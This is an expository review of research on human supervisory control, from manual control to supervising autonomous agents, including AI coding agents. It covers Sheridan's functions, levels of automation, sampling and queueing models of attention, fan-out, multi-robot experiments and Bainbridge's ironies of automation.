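# From manual control to supervision of autonomous machine agents: what it demands of human attention

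## From operating a machine to supervising it

In manual control, a person continuously senses the state of a process and acts on it directly. Supervisory control leaves that continuous work to an automated system, while the person sets its goals, watches it run and intervenes now and then. Since the middle of the twentieth century, plant operators, pilots, drone crews, drivers and programmers have all moved some way from manual towards supervisory control. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have spent much of that time investigating how this shift affects human attention.

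A pilot holding an aircraft at 10,000 feet by hand looks at the altimeter every few seconds. When the needle creeps up, she eases the control column forward, waits for the aircraft to respond and looks again. She also feels the force she needs on the column change as ice builds up on the wings, so she notices the change without deliberately checking for it.

Then she engages the autopilot, which compares the measured altitude with the one she selected and moves the elevator to correct any difference. She no longer does the sensing and correcting herself. Instead, she has to select the right altitude, confirm that the autopilot has accepted it, check now and then that the aircraft stays there, work out what is wrong if it doesn't, and fly by hand again if the autopilot fails. She also no longer feels the control column, so the autopilot can compensate for the ice without her noticing until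 it reaches its limit and disconnects. She then has to fly a badly trimmed aircraft with little idea why.

### Sheridan's definition and the five functions

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed much of the early theory of this role. The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with the supervisor of a human staff, who gives general directives and receives summaries while the staff work out the details. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict definition and a looser one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The computer closes the loop by measuring the result of an action and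 using the measurement to choose the next one, as an autopilot does with altitude.

The looser sense includes computers that only condense data for display, or that expand a command into detailed actions without measuring the result. The supervisor may not be able to tell whether her computer fits the stricter sense or only the looser one, because either way she sees and acts through it. If it fits only the looser one, nobody corrects an error unless she does. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

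Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions, and they ask quite different things of attention.

- **Planning** is deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. It needs concentrated thought, but the supervisor can usually do it before the clock starts.
- **Teaching** (the 1984 report has "instructing") is putting the plan into a form the computer can execute. Someone who wants a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt has to spell out the grip, the half turn, the pull, and the force below which the nut counts as free. The work is short and exacting, and an omission stays invisible until the machine runs.
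- **Monitoring** is watching operation that is normally fine, and making small adjustments. It takes attention for long stretches, gives little back, and often has to cover several systems at once.
- **Intervening** is breaking into the loop to stop a task, start another or act by hand. It demands full attention at once, often from someone who was thinking about something else.
- **Learning** is taking from experience what will make the next plan better. It competes with the next job for the same hours.

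These functions run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a fast loop within monitoring, a slower one from intervening back to teaching, and the slowest from learning back to planning. For the pilot, those might take seconds, minutes and whole flights. In a later essay, *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions, with diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The extra step seems worth having because seeing that the altitude is wrong takes a moment, while finding out why can take much longer.

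Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the five functions to AI agents. An agent here is a machine, physical or software, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step commands. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she will find some harms too late. Baum and colleagues also regard monitoring as the hardest function to perform well for long, so they shift most of the supervisor's effort to before and after the run. Beforehand, she writes rules, constraints and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and afterwards she reads the logs and amends the rules. The argument is philosophical, with no experiment to test it, and depends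 heavily on people's ability to say in advance what they care about.

### Degree of automation

How much is left for the supervisor depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a scale of ten levels. In paraphrase:

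1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
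10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person.

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, gives two military examples of these levels. In the lower-level example, a planner has to match missiles to missions. At level 2, the planner gets detailed tables and simple filtering. At level 3, a search algorithm narrows the choice and a graphical display shows the result. In preliminary trials, military personnel found the tables too much work, but felt that the graphical display left out detail they needed to understand the problem.

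The Patriot air-defence missile has two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch (level 5). In the automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto one (level 6). The modes are only one level apart, but an operator who is looking elsewhere prevents a launch at level 5 and permits it at level 6. The permission prompts of AI coding tools, which require a person to approve an action before a software agent carries it out, are at level 5.

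A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which part of the task the machine does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split tasks into four stages, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists as information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A chime that sounds when the aircraft strays from 10,000 feet automates some information acquisition and analysis but no action. Altitude hold automates nearly all the action but leaves the choice of altitude to the pilot.

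Cummings and colleagues expect too much automation to cause lost skill, lost awareness, brittleness in novel situations and slow takeovers. They expect too little to cause overload, biased decisions, inconsistency and complacency. Including complacency here is odd, because most writers blame it on automation that does a great deal reliably.

A more basic doubt is whether stages and levels predict what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe operators of complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and real-life observation is frustrating. The scales are still useful for describing who does what, but they are less well supported as a theory of behaviour.

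### From process plants to software agents

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers worked first on displays and controls, then on mathematical models of the whole control loop, including the person, and then on computers that help with the operator's decisions or carry them out.

Process plants moved to supervision early. By the 1970s, electronic controllers held individual temperatures, pressures and flows at values chosen by operators. *What is a supervisory system?* (Nimmo, 2007) describes how the first plant computers, in the early 1970s, began to change those values themselves, for instance during the start-up of a polymer process whose material changes as it runs. Operators then supervised the computer, which in turn supervised the controllers.

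In cockpits, autopilots and flight management computers first took over holding a course, then much of the navigation. In *Automation in Aviation*, Chialastri describes automation as one of the main causes of the fall in the accident rate, but adds that it also introduced new types of accident.

Remote operation changed how many machines one person handles as well as what that person does. Sato, Politowicz and colleagues, in *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, distinguish three human roles in operating future air taxis and delivery aircraft. A pilot controls one aircraft. An operator manages an estimated 10 to 15 by assigning flight paths. An assistant gives highly automated aircraft their goals and helps when something fails. Under the paper's definition, the operator cannot fly an aircraft directly, even in an emergency.

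Automation reached cars later than aircraft. It was only beginning to do so when Sheridan wrote *Automation*, but many drivers now supervise systems that steer, brake and accelerate together. Software agents are the newest case. Programmers who used to write each line now give an agent a task, and it reads files, edits code and runs tests before handing over the result. Baum and colleagues point out that Sheridan built his framework for physical systems with a clear ground truth. A pilot can compare the aircraft's altitude with one number, but someone reviewing four hundred changed lines of code has no such number, and passing tests verify only the behavior they cover.

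### The vocabulary of failure

The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency of people to miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them. A guard watching camera screens for an intruder is more likely to miss one late in the watch than early. Sato and colleagues cite Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which detection dropped within half an hour. The cause is still disputed. Some theories attribute the decline to the task using up attention, and others to attention drifting to unrelated thoughts.

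*Complacency* is checking automation less often than its failure rate and the consequences of a missed failure warrant. A pilot who stops looking at the altimeter because the autopilot has never failed might be complacent, but judging that requires a standard for how often she should have looked. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* uses a definition from Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) that has no such standard. It equates complacency with failing to detect a failure of the automation, so any missed failure counts as complacency, even if the person was checking at a sensible rate and was unlucky. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the opposite error, in which operators make the system unstable by intervening too often, because they distrust it or simply like to be involved.

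*Situation awareness* has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The pilot sees that her altitude is 10,200 feet and rising, realises that she has selected the wrong mode, and foresees a conflict with the traffic above. Situation awareness is awkward to measure because, as Cummings and colleagues note, questioning people during a task may disrupt it. They also note that researchers disagree about how closely awareness tracks performance.

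People who have been watching a machine rather than operating it, such as the pilot with the iced-up aircraft, are slower and worse at detecting problems, diagnosing them and taking over. This is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, use the term to cover lost situation awareness, over-reliance and falling vigilance. Used this way, the term cannot also explain them. The takeover, in which the supervisor resumes the task by hand after the automation fails or hands it back, is called the *return to manual control*.

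A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which she uses to explain and predict it. A pilot who believes the autopilot always levels off at the altitude she selects will be surprised in a mode where it doesn't. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) distinguishes how definite such a model is from how well it matches the truth. A supervisor can easily have a definite model that is wrong. *Transparency* is how far a display shows what an agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A mode indicator that reads "climbing, will level at 10,000" would have helped this pilot.

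Two more terms apply when a person supervises several agents. *Neglect time* is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the person must spend on it when it needs attention. A survey drone that flies for ten minutes on one instruction and takes one minute to instruct has a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of one minute.

### Kinds of evidence

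Laboratory experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, since the experimenter can change the reliability of the automation and hold everything else constant. Their weaknesses are inexperienced participants and low stakes. Sheridan and Hennessy held that only experienced operators show real supervisory behaviour, and they report an estimate that this typically takes at least 100 to 400 hours of experience, which is far more than most laboratory volunteers get.

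Simulators let researchers put trained crews in a realistic setting and stage a failure that might occur once in a career. But crews half expect a failure in a simulator, so they may behave differently than they would if it surprised them. In a complex simulation, the crew's actions also change what happens next, so no two runs are quite alike.

In studies of people working with AI coding agents, the software can record every prompt, approval and edit, a convenience that older fields lacked. But these studies become outdated quickly because the agents change within months, and researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as a missed error.

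Records from deployed systems cover real work with real consequences, often across many cases. But they lack experimental control, and plants or companies that look comparable may differ in management, training and operating philosophy. A log also shows that someone pressed "approve" but not whether they read anything first. Researchers can use surveys to ask about that and reach many people cheaply, but the answers are self-reports. In his essay, Sheridan urged the field to monitor people's actual behavior.

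Accident investigations reconstruct a single failure in more detail than any other source, covering the design, the training and the organisation. They are also slow. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a study of nuclear plant failures that needed nearly 120 hours of analysis per event and had four major events to work with. Because investigations start from a bad outcome, they rarely include supervisors who caught the same fault in time. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted control systems to record operators' recoveries as well as their errors, partly so that operators would get credit for the recoveries.

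## Models of how a supervisor should divide attention

A supervisor with several instruments or machines to watch can look directly at only one at a time, and the others may change while she does. Formal theories of monitoring set out how often she should look at each, given how fast it changes, how likely it is to fail and how serious a missed failure would be. Most of them describe an ideal supervisor, and researchers have used eye-tracking and simulated robot teams to find out how far real people depart from this ideal.

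### Senders's sampling model

The psychologist John Senders started from a result in communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second (its bandwidth), an engineer can reconstruct it from at least 2W regular samples per second. A pointer that swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz, so someone who wants to know its position at all times has to look at it at least every five seconds.

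*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, also models how long each look takes. The duration is K log₂(A/E) + C, where A is the typical size of the pointer's swings, E is the reading error the observer can accept, K is the time she needs per bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving and settling the eyes. Halving the acceptable error adds K seconds to every look. The share of her time an instrument takes up is the number of looks per second multiplied by the length of a look.

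Here is the calculation for three cockpit instruments, with invented bandwidths and half a second per look:

| Instrument | Bandwidth W (hertz) | Looks per second (2W) | One look every | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 seconds | 5% |
| Airspeed indicator | 0.10 | 0.2 | 5 seconds | 10% |
| Attitude indicator | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 seconds | 25% |

The three instruments together take 40% of the pilot's time. A fourth with a bandwidth of 0.64 hertz would need another 64%, bringing the total to 104%, and the pilot could not keep up with all four however they scanned. Senders and colleagues suggested using this sum to decide whether a panel had room for another instrument.

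The results of Senders's first published test were close to the predicted 2W looks per second, where W is a dial's bandwidth in hertz. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that they looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second. But when five high-school students watched six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the fastest dial (0.48 hertz) about 0.47 times per second instead of the predicted 0.96, and at the slowest (0.03 hertz) about 0.20 times instead of 0.06.

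Some of the shortfall on the fast dials may arise because researchers count two looks in a row at the same dial as one. Senders and colleagues calculated that, if the order of looks is otherwise random, the observed rate for a dial falls by the fraction of all looks that go to it. For the six dials, this correction lowers the expected rate on the fastest from 0.96 to about 0.58, which is much closer to what the students did. It makes almost no difference to the slowest, so it can't explain why the students looked at that dial three times as often as they needed to. Forgetting might explain it, because an observer who has forgotten where a slow pointer was is as uncertain as if it had moved.

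Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Senders had insisted that his theory applied only to practised observers, but these students had only 20 seconds of practice with a single dial, and their looking still matched his results closely. They were probably reacting to the pointers' positions and speeds rather than following a learned schedule. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and a fast-moving pointer drew their eyes even on a dial that was usually slow. They responded within half a second to only about half of the limit crossings, and to 31% of those on the slowest dial.

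An observer needs peripheral vision to see a pointer speed up on a dial she isn't looking at. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, therefore repeated the task with everything hidden except a window that followed the person's gaze. Without peripheral vision, people no longer divided their looks effectively among the dials. The summary in the *Supplementary data for the article Expectancy or Salience?* (2023) describes salience (how much something stands out) as the main driver of attention in this task. The published article more cautiously attributes attention to both salience and bandwidth.

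### The costs of looking and of missing

A pilot usually needs to know only whether the altitude is within limits, rather than everything the altimeter has done. Senders and colleagues call this check-reading. They concede that Senders's participants were check-reading too, and that how often they looked at a dial rose in proportion to its bandwidth only because all the dials had equally large swings and equally distant limits. For check-reading, they propose instead that the observer look again once the chance that the signal has passed its limit exceeds a threshold, which depends on the burden of looking and the harm of missing an excursion.

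Suppose the pilot looks and finds the signal at a distance Y from its average. Her best forecast for some seconds later is ρY, where ρ is the correlation between the signal now and the signal then. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as time passes. Her uncertainty grows meanwhile, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the signal's own standard deviation. If the limit is L, the next look is due when

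ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

and n reflects the risk she accepts (2.33 for a 1% risk). Take a limit two standard deviations from the average and a correlation that decays exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds. If she finds the signal at its average, she can wait 6.7 seconds. If she finds it halfway to the limit, she should look again after 1.3 seconds. The people in the replication, who looked more at pointers near the limit, were at least departing from a fixed schedule in the right direction.

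A machine that works normally until it fails is easier to analyse, because there is no drift to watch for. Suppose the supervisor checks it every T hours and failures occur λ times an hour. Each check incurs a loss c, and each failure incurs a loss m for every hour it goes unnoticed.

1. Checking costs c/T per hour.
2. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours and costs mT/2.
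3. Failures therefore cost λmT/2 per hour.
4. The first cost falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives T = √(2c/λm).

If a check costs 1 unit, the machine fails once in 100 hours and an unnoticed failure costs 200 units an hour, the best interval between checks is one hour. It lengthens to two hours if failures are four times rarer, or shortens to half an hour if they are instead four times as costly. The total cost is not very sensitive to the interval. With the original figures, checking every two hours instead of every hour raises it by only a quarter, from 2 units an hour to 2.5.

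The square root depends on the assumption that damage builds up steadily. But some failures do all their damage at once unless someone catches them within a fixed time d, such as the 15 seconds a Patriot operator has to veto a launch. Call the damage M. If the interval T between checks is longer than d, the supervisor catches a failure in time with probability d/T, so each check prevents λdM of damage on average. If that is more than c, she should check at intervals of d; otherwise she should not check at all. When d is very short, an alarm is probably more practical than checking.

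When a supervisor has several machines to watch, looking at one delays looking at the others. Jaime Carbonell included this delay in a 1966 model. In the model, an instrument's risk is the probability that it has passed its limit, multiplied by the severity of the consequences if it has. This probability grows after each look, and the observer should always look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Eisma and colleagues note that Carbonell's group tested the model successfully, but that it has received little attention since.

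### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues took a more descriptive approach with SEEV, a model they introduced in 2003. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In outline:

probability of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

where each term has its own weight. Salience is how much something stands out, such as a flashing light. Effort is how far the eyes or head must move. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, which is close to Senders's bandwidth. Value is how much it matters if she misses it.

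An ideal supervisor would divide attention according to expectancy and value alone, because neither a flashing light nor a short eye movement makes information worth more. A designer can help by making the important things stand out and putting them close together. The model also predicts that a pilot may seldom check the autopilot that compensates for ice, because it does so without any signal and has never failed before, even though a failure would matter a great deal.

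Eisma and colleagues describe the experimental support for SEEV as widespread, citing studies of pilots and of drivers using in-vehicle technology. They also describe three small experiments by Michael Fleetwood, each with five people, that varied rough equivalents of all four factors. The time people spent on a dial changed with its bandwidth, the points at stake, whether it flashed, and how long they had to wait for a new dial to appear. In the replication of Senders's work, effort made a large difference. Looks per second rose by 1.00 for each extra hertz of bandwidth when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, but by only 0.44 when the fastest dials were at the corners.

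It is harder to show that the four factors are separate. A fast dial is also a salient one, and people may assume it is important because it moves so much. The same problem affected one of the earliest eye-movement studies, from 1950, in which Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings. They concluded that pilots look most often at the most important instruments. Neville Moray later suggested that those instruments might have been the ones that moved fastest, but nobody could check because Fitts's group hadn't recorded the readings. Eisma and colleagues recorded the readings in their own study, but they used SEEV to organise their results and did not test whether it fits better than a queueing model such as Carbonell's.

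### When is a supervisor complacent?

In 2000 Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used the idea of an optimal checking rate to criticize research on complacency. They argued that before calling a supervisor complacent, a researcher has to state the best rate and show that she checked less often. Even a supervisor who checks at the best rate will miss failures that happen while she is properly looking at something else. The deadline case above is an extreme example, because checking there does more harm than good. The ideal supervisor never checks and misses every failure, but it would be odd to call her complacent.

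Researchers who measure complacency by missed failures reply that hardly anyone knows the best monitoring rate outside a simple experiment, since it depends on failure rates that operators have to guess and on costs that people dispute. Researchers can instead compare groups who face the same failures and the same other work but have had different experience of the automation. If one group misses far more failures, its monitoring has got worse in a way that matters for safety, whatever the ideal rate is.

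Both sides seem to be right about different questions. Comparing groups can show that experience of reliable automation makes people miss more, but not that they were unreasonable, because someone who has seen few failures has good grounds for checking less. Moray and Inagaki's test is the right one for blame, but it is demanding. A further complication is that losses rise slowly as checks become less frequent, so a supervisor could check half as often as she should and lose very little.

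*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts what Moray and Inagaki asked for. It measures the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applies that measure to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

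More surprisingly, the best strategy in the same model did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the square-root rule, in which rarer failures always justify longer intervals between checks. A deadline could explain this, because if failures do their damage after a fixed time, the best interval is that time for any failure rate high enough to make checking worthwhile. Either way, the optimum depends heavily on how the researcher describes the harm from a missed failure, so two researchers could judge the same supervisor differently.

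### Fan-out: how many agents can one person supervise?

The models so far deal with looking. An agent also needs the supervisor to intervene from time to time, for example to give it a new goal or get it out of trouble. *Fan-out* is an estimate of how many agents one person can keep working. It depends on each agent's neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT).

Each agent goes through a cycle of length NT + IT, and takes up IT of the supervisor's time in each cycle. The number of agents she can fit in is therefore (NT + IT)/IT, or

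fan-out = NT/IT + 1

A survey drone that flies for ten minutes on one minute of instruction has a fan-out of 11, because its supervisor can instruct ten others like it while it flies.

That figure leaves her no spare time, and it only works if the drones need her strictly one after another. If two need her at once, one has to wait, and a waiting drone gets nothing done. Senders and colleagues had described the same problem for instruments, which "queue up and wait their turn" for the observer's attention. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula in 2008:

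fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time includes both the time an agent spends in the queue and the time before the supervisor notices that it needs her. If each drone waits a minute and a half on average, the fan-out drops from 11 to 5.

The correction is difficult to apply because waiting time grows with the number of drones, which is what the formula is supposed to predict. A designer has to measure or simulate the waiting time at each team size before she can use the formula.

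Interaction time isn't fixed either. If a coding agent works for 12 minutes and a programmer takes four minutes to review the result properly, her fan-out is 4. If she skims the result in one minute, her fan-out rises to 13, but only because she is checking less. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that overseeing software agents is shifting from giving commands to allocating attention. Fan-out measures how many agents a supervisor can attend to, but not whether each gets enough attention.

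### Tests on multi-robot teams

Experiments confirm that there is a limit, though it varies a lot with the task. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Studies of air traffic control have found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. In both cases, the supervisor gave only high-level instructions.

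A supervisor can handle fewer robots when each robot needs more help. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a building with an unknown layout. Operators scored a point for each object fetched and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots.

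With eight robots, operators sent too many in early and then spent the last minute trying to get them out. They could have matched their six-robot scores by leaving two robots idle, but only three operators used fewer robots than they had. Their scores therefore dropped partly because they allocated their attention poorly, and a computer might help with that.

Crandall and colleagues built a model to provide this help. It used records of how a robot's state changed with and without attention, and of how long operators took to choose the next robot, rather than single averages for neglect and interaction time. From these records it computed which kind of robot the operator should serve first in each minute of the mission. For eight robots, the model predicted an improvement of nearly three points.

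Twelve new people then tried three versions of the interface. In the manual version, they chose the next robot themselves. In the guided version, the computer highlighted a recommended robot, which they could ignore. In the automatic version, the computer chose. Scores did not improve as predicted. They were slightly lower in the automatic version than in the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant.

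The predictions were wrong partly because the model had assumed that interaction times would stay the same. People needed about 1.6 seconds longer per robot in the automatic version than in the manual one, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. The predictions were also wrong because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut one of the operators' tasks from 20 seconds to 15.

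Crandall and colleagues concluded that a model should guide an operator's attention rather than dictate it. Eight of the 12 participants liked the guided version best, and eight liked the automatic one least, although it reduced their reported workload. This is good evidence about what people will accept but weaker evidence about performance, since the guided version did no better than the manual one and 12 people are too few to detect a modest difference. The stronger argument for guidance is that the model was wrong in ways its designers hadn't foreseen, and an operator who is free to ignore a bad recommendation can limit the damage.

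Telling people the best rule in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Cummings and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Moray and others gave participants an optimal scheduling rule. Under enough time pressure, the participants couldn't follow it and fell back on much poorer rules of thumb. In another experiment, operators of several drones who could see predictions of busy periods became so absorbed in perfecting an uncertain schedule that they neglected problems they could have solved at once.

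Another way around the limit is to put an agent between the operator and the robots. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, tested RoboLeader, a US Army route-planning agent. The operator deals with RoboLeader, which manages the robots, so in principle her interaction time no longer grows with each robot added. Participants had to manage a convoy's route, spot targets and keep track of the situation. Giving RoboLeader more autonomy improved their overall performance and reduced their workload.

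The benefit varied between people, however. People with low spatial ability kept improving as autonomy increased, while those with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level. Only people who rated their own control of attention as good benefited. A formula like fan-out, which gives one number for everybody, can't reflect these differences. The results also cast doubt on the hope that automation will help most where attention is weakest.

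Fan-out also treats all agents as alike. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone. Other vehicles could be in eight positions around the car, or in 14 positions at three heights around the drone, and up to three would suddenly close in. Participants reported lower situation awareness and higher workload with the drone. They rated the situation as more demanding and their understanding of it as poorer, but they didn't report having less attention to give.

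In some trials a vest vibrated to show where the danger was. Participants reported better awareness with the vest than with screens alone, and no higher workload, even when the screens were off. This fits SEEV, since a vibration stands out and takes no eye movement to notice. But participants rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are more closely associated with confidence than with accurate knowledge. Each trial also involved one vehicle and a hazard that arrived within seconds, whereas a real supervisor might watch several vehicles for hours before a hazard appears.

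## Why a supervisor must understand, predict and redirect the agent

Sampling and queueing models describe where a supervisor should look and how often, on the assumption that when she looks, she can tell whether something is wrong and knows what to do about it. That assumption is reasonable when she is checking a pointer against a painted limit. But someone supervising a flight computer with many modes, or a software agent halfway through a long job, can look at the right display and still not know whether to step in. She needs to understand what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and be able to redirect it.

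### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervisors tend to lack this knowledge when they most need it. She wrote mainly about process plants and took some examples from flight decks. Strauch (2017), in a retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counted 1,800 works that had cited the paper by late 2016. Strauch connects the paper with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems to get rid of human error. Bainbridge replied that designers can rarely remove the operator entirely, and that trying to do so makes the operator's remaining job harder.

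The argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest.
2. The rest consists mainly of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. Both jobs need knowledge and skill that come from regularly controlling the process.
4. Automation takes away that regular control.

If all four hold, the operator gradually loses the ability to do the job left to her. The problem is worst when the automation is good, because she gets little practice. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

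Designers tend to automate what they can specify, but they don't have to leave the rest to a person. Bainbridge recommends that a process shut itself down when that is simple and cheap, so nobody has to take over. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. So the argument that a person must be able to take over applies mainly to processes that have to keep running, such as flying an aircraft. It also needs adjusting for general-purpose software agents, whose users decide job by job what to delegate and could keep some work for practice.

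Bainbridge gives two reasons why monitoring is harder than it sounds. First, because of the vigilance decrement, an alarm has to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Second, when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and from more information, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement may not be good enough to assess those decisions either. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

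Checking a result is often much easier than producing it, as it is for a pilot checking her altitude, so it seems too strong to claim that supervision is close to impossible in general. It gets close to impossible only when the supervisor has no independent standard for a good result.

Bainbridge distinguishes manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and a picture of its current state. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while novices make it swing above and below the target. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may make it swing too, and she can't easily tell whether a fault in the process or her own clumsy correction is the cause. Her knowledge of the process also fades with disuse. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people remember best what they have used and had feedback on.

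Operators can build a picture of the plant's current state in minutes, whereas manual skill and general knowledge take months. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A simulator can restore skill and general knowledge, but it can't show an operator what the real plant has been doing for the last half hour. Even a well-trained operator who has to take over suddenly must act without that picture.

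How much practice automation removes depends on how people run the plant. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator sessions if that is impractical. Nobody can programme a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers have to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Experiments on the return to manual control have to test how fast such skills fade.

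Early experiments gave mixed support to the idea that automation leaves people less prepared. Strauch cites Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring it. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath and Young in which manual control was better for a single control loop, but an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they didn't also have to fly it. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest when automation leaves a supervisor with little to do, and weaker when it relieves someone who was overloaded.

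### Autopilot modes that surprise pilots

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with knowledge of the process. Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that pilots also lacked knowledge of the automation, particularly its modes. A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. In one airliner, for example, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one at 2.5 degrees, so pilots had to check the mode to know which they had asked for.

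A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. In a word processor, this can only happen when the user does something. A flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing, also changes modes without the pilot doing anything, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude or is about to leave its safe range of speeds. Pilots therefore need *mode awareness*, which means knowing which mode is active and what it will do next. Researchers call it an *automation surprise* when the automation does something the crew did not expect.

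In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and the other six were finishing their training. Each pilot flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters staged problems along the way and, in quiet moments, asked the pilots what the automation would do next.

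Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the engines towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the throttles will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

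The pilots' predictions were also poor. Only five could name both main mode indications that appear during take-off, and only one could give the full sequence. Later in the flight, the experimenters switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the indications had disappeared. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a bad way to show a fault.

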